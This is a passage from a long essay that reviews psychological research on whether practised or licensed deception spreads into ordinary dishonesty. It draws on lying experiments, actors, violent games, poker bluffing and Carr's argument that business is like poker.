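Adults already know how to lie, so experiments on them, unlike the training studies with three-year-olds, test whether repeated lying makes lying easier. It could become easier because it takes less mental effort, because it feels less bad, or because the person comes to see himself as a liar and so feels he has less to lose by lying again. These changes need not happen together. After ten years, for example, a card player might bluff without effort but still feel sick when he lies to his sister.

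### Less effort

Lying is usually harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to hold back the true answer and keep the false one consistent with what else he has said. In *The Ease of Lying*, Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues (2011) tested whether practice reduces the effort. They asked 63 students about everyday activities, such as whether they had bought a newspaper, and the colour of the answer labels showed the students whether to lie. Every student had to lie in half of their answers to the test questions. The researchers mixed in other questions, on which one group always lied, another always told the truth, and a comparison group did each half the time.

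The students who often lied made fewer mistakes when lying about the test questions, and slightly more when telling the truth. Lying still seemed to slow them down a little. The effect was about half the size of the comparison group's, but that difference could have been due to chance. Students who mostly told the truth found lying much harder. Practice therefore affected questions outside the practised set, but the researchers measured this only during the practice.

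Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (*Learning to Lie*, 2012) checked whether the effect lasted. They gave 42 students a similar task before, during and after a longer period of practice, and measured how much longer the students took to lie than to tell the truth.

| Extra time needed to lie (milliseconds) | Test questions, before | Test questions, during | Test questions, after | Practice questions, before | Practice questions, after |
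|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lied in practice | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| Lied half the time | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| Mostly told the truth | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

The frequent liars' advantage on the test questions disappeared once the practice ended, and the three groups no longer differed significantly. Lying remained easy only on the questions they had lied about repeatedly. The temporary improvement may have occurred because people answer faster when a question calls for the same kind of response as the last one. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small general effect, and Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that training over several days might have a larger effect.

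An undercover officer who has told people a hundred times that he grew up in Leeds will probably come to say it as fluently as the truth. These results give little reason to think that he will also lie more fluently to his wife about where he was on Saturday. Rousseau's worry about actors depends on a general talent for deceit, which this kind of practice didn't produce.

The researchers told the students to lie, and the lies fooled nobody, so they were about as licensed as lies can be. But no student had to decide whether to lie, so the experiments could measure only skill. Even the effect of practice on skill is disputed. An earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues found that practice made no difference, and *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* notes that no study had found people lying faster than they told the truth.

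### Less guilt

The best-known evidence that lying comes to feel less bad is a 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues, described in *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016). Volunteers were given a better picture of a jar of pennies than their partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, and advised the partner on how much money was in it. In some rounds a volunteer earned more if the partner guessed too high, and believed that the partner didn't know this. Over 60 rounds the volunteers' exaggerations grew slightly but steadily. They did not grow when only the partner stood to gain.

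Some of the volunteers played in a brain scanner. The researchers looked mainly at the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and found it responded less to a lie late in the experiment than to a lie of the same size early on. The more the response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. This fits the idea that guilt wears off, but only 25 people were scanned, and the scans did not measure guilt directly. Engelmann and Fehr recommend tracking people's bodily arousal as they lie and asking them whether they notice their standards slipping.

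These volunteers had no licence to deceive, since each thought he was misleading a partner who trusted his advice. This matters because guilt can wear off only in people who feel it, so an officer who is ashamed of deceiving someone who has been kind to him may be at more risk than a poker player who sees nothing wrong with bluffing. But lies that benefited only somebody else did not escalate, which is slightly reassuring about officers who lie for the public's benefit.

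Lying may also grow because the temptation grows slowly. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, describe experiments by David Welsh and colleagues (2015) that tested this. In one, 92 people saw dots flash on a screen 50 times and had to say which side had more, but they could earn more by giving the wrong answer. Opportunities to cheat increased gradually for half of them and appeared suddenly in the last five rounds for the rest. At the end, when both groups faced the same temptation, those whose opportunities had increased gradually cheated more.

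Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of the data found that 26.1% of the gradual group (12 people) ended up choosing the better-paid answer every time, compared with 6.5% of the other group (three people). They argue that gradual change makes it easier for people to find excuses, such as that the dots vanish too fast for anyone to be blamed for a mistake. However, Welsh and colleagues asked about excuses just before the final rounds, when all 15 of these people had already started cheating continuously, so the excuses may have come after the cheating. The gradual group also had more time to learn that nobody punished cheats, which could have made them bolder without dulling their consciences.

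Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether repeated lying escalates. In *Beyond monetary value* (2024), cheating for money rose from 11% in the first block of trials to 45% in the last. Reis and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found a slight decline over time. They suggest that payment may explain why their result differed from that of Garrett and colleagues, because they paid people for every correct trial while Garrett and colleagues paid for one at random. A review by Johannes Abeler and colleagues covered 90 studies in which people privately saw a random result, such as a die roll, and reported it for money. It found no clear trend in the studies with repeated decisions.

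People who get used to lying may stop as soon as it no longer earns them money. *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2019) tested this with a game closer to poker than the jar of pennies is. A seller drew a card that showed whether an imaginary product was good or bad, then talked to a buyer, who had to guess which it was. Both knew that the seller earned more if the buyer guessed "good", so the buyer had reason to be suspicious.

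Some sellers began with high stakes, earning €30 if the buyer guessed "good" and nothing otherwise. When the product was bad, they lied 87% of the time. After six to eight rounds the stakes dropped, so that sellers earned €18 if the buyer guessed "good" and €12 otherwise, and lying fell to 27%. Sellers who began with these low stakes lied 48% of the time. In a second experiment, using online chat, sellers who had moved from high stakes to low lied 37% of the time, against 49% for sellers who had faced low stakes throughout. That difference wasn't significant, but if high stakes had made lying a habit, the sellers who started with them should have lied more.

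Belot and van de Ven's experiment is probably the most relevant of those on repeated lying, because the deceived party knew the rules. It is still a weak test of habituation, since the sellers practised for only an hour or so and were tested in the same game. Belot and van de Ven also asked participants how often they played bluffing games such as poker, but they collected the answers for another project and do not report them.

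Reeck and Ariely found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the scanner data from the jar experiment. When exaggerating earned the volunteers money at their partner's expense, 52% ended up lying continuously, compared with 8% when it cost them money and helped only their partner. The same people took part in both conditions, so their circumstances mattered more than any habit they had formed.

### Seeing oneself as a liar

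One of Reeck and Ariely's experiments is evidence against the idea that people who lie repeatedly conclude that they are liars and stop resisting. They gave 79 people the dots task and paid them more for answering "left", whether or not it was correct. Half saw a running total of their earnings, and 45% of them ended up answering "left" every time. The others saw how often they had answered "left" and "right", and only 10% of them did the same. If noticing their own cheating led people to accept that they were cheats, the second group should have cheated more.

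The continuous cheaters rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the other participants rated theirs, and they judged continuous cheating in general about as harshly as the others did, so they had not persuaded themselves that cheating was fine. But they said they would feel less ashamed than the others of taking a ream of paper from work. This hints at spillover, though it was one of several answers to a question about an imaginary theft, and they may have been less easily ashamed before the experiment began.

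People's professional identity might also affect their honesty. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal reported an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Half answered questions about their work and half about everyday matters such as watching television. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side could win them money. The bankers asked about work reported wins on 58.2% of tosses. The others reported 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from honest people. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect.

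The bankers who had not been thinking about work behaved roughly honestly, as one would expect if people can keep a role apart from the rest of their lives. This counts against the popular interpretation of the experiment, that banking makes people dishonest. But the coin toss had nothing to do with banking, so if the result is right, merely thinking about the role led bankers to apply its standards to an unrelated task. Bankers also have no licence to deceive, and the experiment did not measure whether any of them had practised deception.

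The result may not hold for bankers in general. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that the banks that agreed to take part may have been unusually honest. Bank cultures may also differ between regions. A famous 2008 study of another reminder found that people cheat less after listing the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories, with 4,674 participants in total, failed to reproduce that finding, according to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018).

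### How far to trust this research

Some published research on dishonesty has relied on fabricated data. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper that reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Other researchers had shown that the data, supposedly from a car insurer, could not be genuine. Dan Ariely, the author who had dealt with the insurer, denies fabricating them. Ariely also co-wrote the paper on the jar experiment and, with Reeck, the 2025 paper, so those results merit independent confirmation. Garrett collected the data for the jar experiment, and Reeck and Ariely have made the data from their three experiments available for others to check.

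Honest researchers can also mislead people by publishing only the experiments that find an effect. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles. He found that 67% were significant at the usual threshold, but estimates that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been. If the significant experiments were repeated exactly, he expects that about 38% would be significant again. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results were more alike than would be expected by chance.

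These figures don't show that any particular paper is wrong, and all of the articles appeared before 2019, when fewer researchers registered their plans in advance. But they do suggest giving more weight to large studies. For example, two experiments with 72 participants each had found that people cheat more under time pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated one of them with 428 people and found no such effect. Many of the experiments on repeated lying had fewer than a hundred participants, so the findings that dishonesty escalated in the jar game and that practice at lying didn't carry over to other questions both need larger replications.

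### Playing at violence

Violent video games are the best-studied test of whether acting out a vice in play leads to the real vice. Players know the violence is pretend, and they may spend years imitating the kind of people Plato would have kept away from his guardians.

Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played more violent games were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after allowing for how aggressive they were at the start. The association was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11, or about 0.08 after allowing for more differences between the children. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 studies and found a correlation of about 0.06, with smaller effects in the better-designed studies.

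The two teams found nearly the same correlation but interpret it differently. If half of all teenagers played violent games and half were aggressive, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that 53% of the players were aggressive, compared with 47% of the others. Drummond and colleagues think an effect this small could easily come from flaws in the studies. Researchers who take it more seriously reply that small effects can add up across millions of players. It is also hard to rule out that more aggressive children choose violent games, since nobody assigned these children their games.

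Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) assigned adults to three groups. One played *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which players steal cars and shoot people, every day for two months. Another played *The Sims 3*, a peaceful game about running a household, and the third played nothing. The researchers measured aggression, empathy and other traits before the two months, straight afterwards and two months later, and found no sign that the violent game had made people more aggressive. The study was small and provides little evidence about children, but it included a baseline measurement, comparison groups, tests outside the game and a delayed follow-up.

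This evidence counts against Plato's fear of imitation more than against Aristotle's account of habit. Someone who plays *Grand Theft Auto* imitates a criminal without hurting anyone, much like an actor playing Iago. Social deduction games such as Werewolf, like poker, involve real deception, because a few players hide their roles and lie to their friends all evening. Two months of playing such games would better test whether licensed lying spreads beyond the game.

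## Actors and the parts they play

Plato feared that mimics absorb what they imitate. Actors are a better test of this than people who play criminals in *Grand Theft Auto*, because they imitate with their own faces and voices, often for weeks, rather than by pressing buttons. Psychologists have studied how actors see themselves, how much they empathise and whether they lose their sense of who they are. But no one seems to have tested the claim, made by critics of the theatre, that actors are less honest than other people offstage.

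### Acting from the outside and from the inside

Some actors work from the outside, starting with voice, posture and gesture and expecting the character's inner life to follow. In Japanese Kabuki and Peking opera, for example, performers learn elaborate systems of gesture. Others work from the inside, starting with the character's mind. The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski taught actors to work out what a character wants and what stands in the way, then to play the scene as if it were happening to them. Lee Strasberg and other American teachers developed his ideas into the Method, in which actors try to feel what the character feels, often by reliving similar experiences of their own. Most theorists of acting think the two approaches complement each other.

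If feeling a character's emotions is what changes an actor, Method actors should be most at risk, and Diderot's great actor, who feels nothing, should be safe. If copying behaviour is enough, an actor who plays a villain using only outward mannerisms, such as a sneer and a limp, is at risk too. Some Method actors also stay in character between rehearsals, which removes the clear boundary they need to keep the role separate from themselves.

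Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 young Canadian actors who had trained in the inside approach. During the scans, the actors silently answered questions such as whether they would go to a party they were not invited to. They answered as themselves, as a close friend would, as themselves in a British accent, and in character as Romeo or Juliet. Parts of the frontal lobe involved in thinking about oneself were less active when the actors answered in character than when they answered as themselves.

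The accent had a similar but weaker effect, even though Brown and colleagues had told the actors to keep their own identity and give their own opinions. Copying how someone speaks may therefore weaken an actor's sense of himself somewhat, even if he doesn't try to share the person's feelings. This would support Plato, who worried about imitation in body and speech as well as in thought. But the effort of keeping up an accent might also have left the actors with less attention for themselves.

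The Swaddle's *Brain Activity of Actors Shows They Really Do Lose Themselves While Performing* describes a study in which researchers called out six actors' own names during rehearsals. A brain region associated with self-awareness responded less than usual to the name while the actors were performing, and normally when they were not. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and a scan during a performance can't show whether any change lasts. But it is what we would expect if actors lose themselves in a part only while playing it.

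### Parts that follow actors home

Some actors report that a part stays with them after the performance. Benedict Cumberbatch, quoted in Orbiter, said his mother found him much curter with her when he was filming *Sherlock*. In ArtsHub's *Out of character*, an acting teacher remembers a gentle, polite student who became rude and aggressive while playing one of the men in a re-enactment. A theatre student quoted in the philosopher Alex Fisher's *Infectious Imagination* says, "You forget who you are sometimes."

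In 1999 Suzanne Burgoyne and colleagues published a study of such experiences, which researchers call *boundary blurring*, based on interviews with student actors. In a drama therapy thesis, *In the Wings*, Arias (2019) cites it among several studies as evidence that professional actors suffer more from depression and anxiety than other people do. Interviews with students can't establish that. They help us learn what blurring feels like, but a student who is short-tempered during a production may be tired, nervous or behind with other work. Cumberbatch may likewise have been curt because he was busy. In any case, these stories are about bad temper and confusion, not lying.

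Hannah and colleagues (1994), in *Acting and Personality-Change*, measured blurring more systematically. Fourteen student actors described themselves using a list of adjectives before rehearsals began, halfway through rehearsals, during the performances and a month after the production ended. The researchers turned each set of answers into a profile of 22 scores and compared it with a profile of the character the student was playing. They expected the students to resemble their characters from the start, because directors would cast them that way, and to grow more like them as the production went on.

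The students did not resemble their characters at the start. Their descriptions of themselves moved towards the characters during rehearsals and performances, so casting doesn't explain the similarity. But a student who had spent the afternoon thinking about why Iago is bitter might tick "bitter" that evening because the word was on his mind. Even if he did feel more bitter, a change during a production could be a mood rather than a change in character.

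### What actors are like

In *Psychological profiles of professional actors*, Nettle (2006) gave online questionnaires to 191 professional actors, most of them British, and compared their answers with those of large samples of the British public. The actors were more extraverted, more open to new experience and more agreeable, and no less conscientious. They also scored higher on a measure of empathy, where the average actor would outscore about 70% of the public.

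The actors' agreeableness doesn't fit well with Rousseau's picture of people without scruples. But agreeable people aren't necessarily honest, and Nettle did not measure Honesty-Humility, the trait that predicts cheating in experiments. The actors also described their own personalities, and they volunteered after seeing notices in places such as a casting newsletter.

Nettle also checked whether the actors' traits varied with how long they had worked in the profession, how many weeks they had worked as actors in the past year, or how much of their income came from acting. He found no significant relationship with any of these. If acting gradually changed people, those who had done more of it should have differed from those who had done less. Nettle concludes that acting probably attracts people with suitable personalities rather than creating them.

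That is the most natural reading, but the study can't rule out an early change. Two-thirds of the actors had trained full-time at drama school, so any effect of training would already have been present when their careers began. The study could also have missed an effect if the actors whom the work changed most had left the profession. And many of the actors had not been acting much. Only about half had more than ten weeks of paid acting work in the past year, and about half earned less than a fifth of their income from it. The typical professional actor may spend far less time pretending than Rousseau supposed.

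*The psychology of professional and student actors* (2020) compared 104 professionals, 100 student actors and 92 people who did not act, and found that the groups differed on nearly all of 26 measures. It compared the groups only once, so selection could explain the differences.

### Losing touch with oneself

Psychologists have paid particular attention to *dissociation*, a break in the connection between a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and sense of identity. It ranges from daydreaming to serious disorders in which people feel unreal or cannot remember important parts of their lives. Acting resembles it in some ways, since actors try to feel real emotions in an unreal situation.

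In most studies, actors report more dissociation than other people. *Dissociation in a Non-clinical Sample of Performing Artists and Athletes* (Trauma Psychology News, 2019) describes one study in which 32% of actors reported clinical levels of dissociation, compared with 23% of a control group. Paula Thomson and Victoria Jaque studied 41 professional actors and found them more self-aware and secure than a control group, according to Backstage's *Are Actors More Emotionally Vulnerable?* But when the researchers raised traumas from the actors' past, more of the actors became confused, fell silent or spoke haltingly. The researchers could not tell whether acting had made the actors more vulnerable or vulnerable people had been drawn to acting.

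*Becoming a Character* (Panero, Michaels and Winner, 2020) favours the second explanation. The study used a questionnaire to measure dissociation in 53 students at an acting conservatory before and after six months of classes. The students scored well above the general population, but their scores did not change significantly. Only one part of the questionnaire accounted for the high scores. Some of its questions may also mean something different to actors, because they ask about experiences that acting teachers encourage, such as becoming so involved in a fantasy that it feels real.

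Panero and Winner (2021), in *Rating the Acting Moment*, looked for a more immediate effect. They asked 44 acting students and 43 other students to perform the same short monologue, and measured dissociation before and after it on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups' average scores rose by 0.16 points. The actors' rise, from 1.92 to 2.08, was statistically significant, and the other students' rise, from 1.82 to 1.98, narrowly missed significance. Panero and Winner take this to suggest that actors dissociate more than other people when they step into a part, but the equal rises give no reason to think that actors react differently from anyone else who performs a speech in front of a camera.

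Two assistants who did not know which students were actors also rated the performances. Their ratings were related to acting experience, but not to how much a student dissociated, empathised or became absorbed. If actors can be convincing without merging with their characters, they can avoid any harm that comes from merging.

### Imagining being someone else

Acting involves a lot of thinking about another person, and some experiments suggest that this alone can change how people see themselves. *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) reports eight studies. In the first, 185 people recalled events such as receiving good news and rated on a sliding scale how good or bad each had felt. They then imagined how a friend who was like them would feel about some of these events, and how an average American would feel about others. Finally, they rated their own memories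 again.

Their memories had moved towards what they had imagined. The average gap between their own ratings and the friend's shrank from 11.3 points to 9.3, and the gap with the average American shrank from 22.9 to 22.0. Ratings of personality traits shifted similarly. In another of the studies, people who judged a stranger's feelings themselves moved closer to the stranger in their own ratings, but people who merely copied down a rating the stranger had supposedly given did not. This suggests that imagining the stranger's feelings mattered, not just the last number they had seen.

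The shifts were small but still detectable a day later. Participants moved less towards people they disliked than towards people they liked, which is reassuring about actors who play villains they dislike. An actor who follows Stanislavski may not dislike the villain, because he has spent weeks finding reasons for what the villain does. However, people who rated the Empire State Building for qualities such as cleanness and symmetry afterwards rated their own physical traits as slightly more like the building's. They presumably hadn't taken on the building's character, so the effect may be partly a matter of which descriptions come to mind most easily.

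In four later studies, some of the same researchers reported that the shift depended on people having their knowledge of themselves in mind while they imagined somebody else (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*). If this holds for acting, reliving his own father's funeral to play Hamlet should change how an actor sees himself more than working on Hamlet's walk would. Nobody has tested this with actors, and the accent result suggests that the difference might not be large.

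*Changing beliefs and behavior through experience-taking* (2012) reports six studies in which people who took on the identity of a story character changed their attitudes and behaviour as well as how they judged themselves. But an actor who comes to see himself as slightly more devious won't necessarily lie more. In the dots experiment, people who could watch their own cheating mount up cheated less than those who could not.

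In *Self-Involving Imagination*, Fisher distinguishes two ways in which imagined attitudes could become real ones. In *export*, a person tries out an imagined attitude, decides that it is right and adopts it. In *contagion*, the attitude leaks into real life although the person does not think it is right. Fisher's example of contagion is Isaac Butler, who wrote a history of Method acting. As a student actor, Butler would stare at a wall for hours after performances, and he recalled that "the nastiness of the character bled into my own personality". He hated what was happening to him, so he had not decided that the nastiness was right.

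Fisher suggests that contagion may work through habit, since people who practise a way of thinking may keep it up after they stop pretending. For example, a smoker might quit by pretending to dislike cigarettes for long enough. Fisher also mentions priming, in which merely thinking about a kind of person is supposed to make people behave like one, but other laboratories have had trouble reproducing some well-known priming experiments.

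Even so, Fisher thinks people rarely acquire very immoral attitudes in this way. They may be unable to imagine wanting to do something terrible, or they may imagine it but take care not to let the attitude spread, which Fisher calls *active quarantine*. An actor playing Iago has to imagine wanting to ruin Othello, so he depends on quarantine. Ordinary dishonesty may also be harder to keep out than murderousness. An actor hardly needs to guard against becoming a murderer after playing Macbeth, but he might not notice that he had begun to make slightly more convincing excuses.

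### Leaving the part behind

Performers have developed ways of leaving a character after a show. *When Testing AI Tests Us* distinguishes *de-roling*, in which performers remind themselves who they are apart from the character, from *debriefing*, in which they discuss the experience with others. A performer might take off the costume as a small ritual, or think of the character as a separate person and a friend. The paper recommends similar techniques to people who test AI systems by posing as malicious users, although they may not want to think of a malicious user as a friend.

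Actors who play patients for medical students to practise on describe something similar in *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*. One compares the character to a coat that the actor hangs up, with the character's problems still in it, before walking away. In about 28 recent performances, another played someone receiving bad news, and did not find it taxing because the part didn't draw on anything personal. This fits the idea that a part is harder to leave when the actor works from their own memories.

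*Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper about how sex workers separate their work from themselves, draws on research that attributes actors' strain to failing to disengage from a character, or "de-role", rather than to acting itself. If that is right, an actor who plays murderers every night and de-roles properly may be better off than one who plays a single sad part and stays in character at home. But the support for de-roling comes mainly from performers' own accounts and from theory. A director could test it by having half of a large cast de-role after each performance while the other half went straight home, then asking the actors' families how they had been behaving, without telling the families which group each actor was in.

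### Acting classes and empathy

Acting may also improve people. Goldstein and Winner (2012) followed primary school children and adolescents who took a year of classes in either acting or another art, such as music or painting. In both age groups, empathy scores rose significantly only among the acting students. The adolescents who studied acting also got better at working out what others were thinking and feeling.

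Ishii and Kanda, in *Acting and Empathy*, find this study more convincing than comparisons between actors and other people because it measured the students before and after the training. However, the students chose their own classes, and the adolescents who chose acting were already better at understanding other people's points of view, so they might have been improving faster anyway. Panero and Winner describe an older experiment with delinquent boys who were poor at taking other people's perspectives. After ten weeks, boys who had repeatedly acted in a skit had improved more than boys who had not.

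In her doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Acting Training on Theory of Mind*, Goldstein also studied what acting teachers of eight- to ten-year-olds covered in class. They taught movement and the characters' motives, with no emphasis on empathy. If the children's gains in empathy are real, they presumably came from practising rather than from being told about empathy. Defenders of acting may welcome this result, but it also supports habituation. If a year of pretending to be other people can make a child more empathetic, it would be odd to insist that pretending can never make anyone worse.

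Greater empathy may not make people more honest, either. Someone who feels for others may be more reluctant to cheat them, but may also tell more kind lies. Understanding what other people think makes it easier to deceive them, as it did for the three-year-olds in the hiding game.

### How to test actors' honesty

Panero and Winner's ratings support one part of Rousseau's argument, that actors are unusually good at seeming to mean what they say. The acting students' performances averaged 3.53 out of 5, and the others' averaged 1.77. Among the acting students, those with more experience did better, although talented students probably also get more parts. Rousseau's further claim that people with this talent will use it to deceive others offstage remains untested.

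Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking the actors and stage crew of several productions to roll a die in private and report the result for money, before rehearsals, during the run and some months later. The crew would make a good comparison group because they work the same late nights with the same people but don't act. Researchers could also test Plato's view by comparing actors who play villains with those who play heroes. Directors don't cast at random, but Hannah and colleagues found no sign that students resembled the characters they were chosen to play, so the comparison might be reasonably fair.

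Die-roll tests of honesty might still fail to detect the seductions Rousseau had in mind. If habits carry over mainly to similar situations, the damage would appear in insincere apologies and declarations of love, so researchers would need to question actors' partners as well as the actors.

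## Poker professionals and the claim that business is poker

Professional poker players make a living by misleading opponents who are trying hard to find out the truth, whereas actors perform for audiences who know they are pretending. If practising licensed deception makes people dishonest, poker professionals should be among the first to show it. But how often a good player bluffs depends more on arithmetic than on a liking for deceit.

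### The arithmetic of a bluff

In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and all players share five face-up cards. A player wins by having the best five-card hand or by being the only one who hasn't folded. Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, asked online players how they would finish several hands. In one, the player holds the six and seven of clubs. The first three shared cards are the five and eight of clubs and the jack of hearts, so any club would give him a flush and any four or nine a straight. The last two are the queen and ace of diamonds, so he gets neither. The pot is $315, and his one remaining opponent has declined to bet.

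If the player doesn't bet either, they will compare cards and he will almost certainly lose. Suppose he bets $210. He wins the $315 if the opponent folds and loses his $210 if the opponent calls. If the probability of a fold is s, his average profit is 315s − 210(1 − s), which is positive when s is more than 210/525, or 40%. In general, a bluff of B into a pot of P must work at least B/(B + P) of the time to avoid losing money on average. That is half the time for a bet the size of the pot and a third of the time for a bet of half the pot.

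The opponent has to pay $210 for a chance to win $525, so he should call with a hand that beats only a bluff if more than two in seven of these bets are bluffs. A player who bluffs more often than this will lose money to opponents who always call. If he bluffs less often, they can safely fold, and he will win little with his good hands. For a bet of this size, the right balance is two bluffs for every five bets with a winning hand.

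The mathematician John von Neumann fully solved a simplified poker game. Ferguson and Ferguson give a shorter derivation of his solution in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Two players each put one unit into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards. The first player can bet or check, in which case they compare numbers at once. If the bet is the size of the pot, he should bet with the best two-ninths of his hands and the worst one-ninth, and check with the rest, so a third of his bets are bluffs.

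A player should bluff with his worst hands because middling hands might win without a bet. Against an opponent who plays correctly, betting with the worst possible hand gains 2/9 of a unit on average, while checking with it gains nothing. With a hand that beats four-ninths of the others, betting still gains 2/9, but checking gains 8/9.

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* reaches the same proportion by a different method. If a player appears to have a 25% chance of holding the winning hand, and the bet is the size of the pot, he should bluff with one in six of his losing hands. Over 120 such hands he would bet 30 winners and 15 losers, so a third of his bets would be bluffs.

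A scrupulous person and a swindler would therefore bluff equally often if they both played perfectly. Real players don't play perfectly, and they profit by bluffing more against someone who folds too easily, but that is also a calculation about the opponent. We therefore can't infer a taste for deceit from how often a professional bluffs. This doesn't prove that thousands of bluffs leave a player unchanged, since an embezzler may be just as calculating.

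### Lies that poker players condemn

The Philosophers' Magazine reports that most full-time players deny there is any right or wrong at the table. But when somebody reminds them of a case like The-G's false claim to hold four aces, they remember plenty of other outrages, many of which broke no formal rule.

Poker professionals' manners also suggest that they know when their licence to deceive ends. When an opponent calls a bluff on the last round, the bluffer usually says "You got me" and throws away his cards. Sometimes he says that he has nothing and waits, in case the opponent's hand is even weaker. Seconds earlier he was trying to convince the same person that his hand was strong. We would expect this if players can keep the game's standards separate from their own, although the bluffer has little to lose by being honest once the bluff has failed.

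Players disagree about whether the licence to deceive covers what they say during a hand. The professional player and writer Mike Caro defends the right "to lie about our hands", and thinks poker without talk is hardly poker. According to his website, Poker1, some British clubs and tournaments forbid players to talk about their hands during play. Either rule can work if everyone knows which one applies before sitting down.

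In Poker1's *My personal poker code of ethics*, Caro urges honest players to confront cheats, not merely refuse to join them, and he counts even small secret partnerships as cheating. Two players who secretly tell each other their cards deceive the others about who is playing against whom. Their opponents agreed to let each player mislead them about his cards, but not to play against a team. Caro's reasons are partly commercial, since he fears that poker will lose its new popularity if the scammers return.

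Players also condemn people who don't pay their debts, and professional poker depends heavily on promises. In *staking*, a backer puts up some or all of a player's money in return for a share of the winnings. Suppose a backer provides $10,000 for a private game in return for half of any profit. The player makes $6,000 but reports only $2,000, so he hands over $1,000 instead of $3,000. The backer may have no way of finding out.

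The player has no licence to deceive his backer, so staking is a natural place to look for spillover. People do back poker players, which suggests that some players are trustworthy about money. But backers choose people they know, and a player caught cheating will struggle to find another backer, so fear of exposure may explain much of the honesty. Agreements about winnings sometimes end in court. After Jamie Gold won $12 million at the 2006 World Series of Poker, Crispin Leyser sued him for half, which he said Gold had promised him. They settled the following year. We can't tell from a famous dispute like this whether poker players break promises more often than other people who make spoken agreements to share large sums.

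Researchers could learn more from online poker, where the site keeps a record of every hand. They could compare what players told their backers with what they had won, and check whether those who had played longer under-reported more.

### Personality and bluffing

If poker attracts manipulative people, players might be less honest than the public before they start playing. Psychologists call a manipulative, cynical outlook *Machiavellianism*. Studies that Palomäki and colleagues cite found that people who score high on it lie more, and cheat more when they are unlikely to get caught.

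Palomäki and colleagues tested whether such people also bluff more. They recruited players from online poker forums and analysed the answers of 490, most of them men. The players filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I enjoy having control over other people", then watched four animated hands and chose at the end of each whether to bet or check. If they bet, they chose an amount and said whether they were bluffing. On average, they bluffed in 45% of the hands and bet about $202 when they did.

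Machiavellian players did not bluff significantly more often than the others. They bluffed for about $11 more for each extra point on a seven-point Machiavellianism scale, but this explained only about 2% of the variation in bluff size. Part of the questionnaire measured amorality, for example by asking whether people would be unethical if it helped them succeed. Players who scored high on that part did not bluff more often or for more money once the researchers had controlled for the other traits and for age, sex, education and income.

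Two other parts of the questionnaire were linked to bluffing. Players who distrusted people made bigger bluffs, and players who liked being in control bluffed more often. A summary by Lancaster University (2016), where one of the researchers worked, suggests that Machiavellian players bluff bigger because they like control, but the detailed results link bigger bluffs to distrust.

A stronger desire for control seems to cost poker players money. Palomäki and colleagues estimated how much an opponent would gain by calling every bet, assuming the bettor holds a winning hand half the time. Bluffs would make up about 38% of bets by players who scored six out of seven for desire for control, and about 34% of bets by those who scored two. The opponent would gain roughly $33 more per bet from the higher-scoring players. At the study's average bet and pot, the balanced share of bluffs would be about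 29%, so both groups bluffed too much.

Experience may weaken the influence of personality on bluffing. Among less experienced players, those who liked control made larger bluffs, but among more experienced players there was no significant link. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is what we would expect if players learn to bluff when the odds favour it rather than when they feel like it.

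The players were not risking their own money, and Palomäki and colleagues did not compare them with non-players, so the study can't show whether poker attracts manipulative people. The players did tend to disagree with the statements about amorality, with an average score of 2.7 out of 7, but most people would probably want to describe themselves that way. The researchers also measured each person's poker experience but did not report whether experienced players were more Machiavellian than beginners. That comparison would have been a simple, if crude, check on whether poker changes people.

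They also did not measure honesty away from the table. Studies that do are hard to find and may not exist. A researcher could start with people who are just taking up the game, because dishonest players may quit or go broke before they become experienced.

### Carr's argument that business is a game

Far more has been written about whether people in business may behave like poker players than about how poker players behave outside the game. Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968) argues that misrepresentation in business is as ethical as bluffing in poker. Gillespie (1983), in *The Business of Ethics*, sets out Carr's argument in steps. Business, like poker, is a form of competition. Its rules differ from those of ordinary social life, and anyone who follows ordinary morality instead is at a serious disadvantage. It is therefore not unethical to follow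 the rules of business, which consist of the law and whatever people in business generally do.

Carr applied the comparison with poker widely. He thought a job applicant could lie about his age or which magazines he liked if the truth would lose him the job, and he defended industrial espionage by arguing that everybody did it. He also defended selling master car keys by post, even though some of the buyers might be thieves, arguing that shops were allowed to sell guns.

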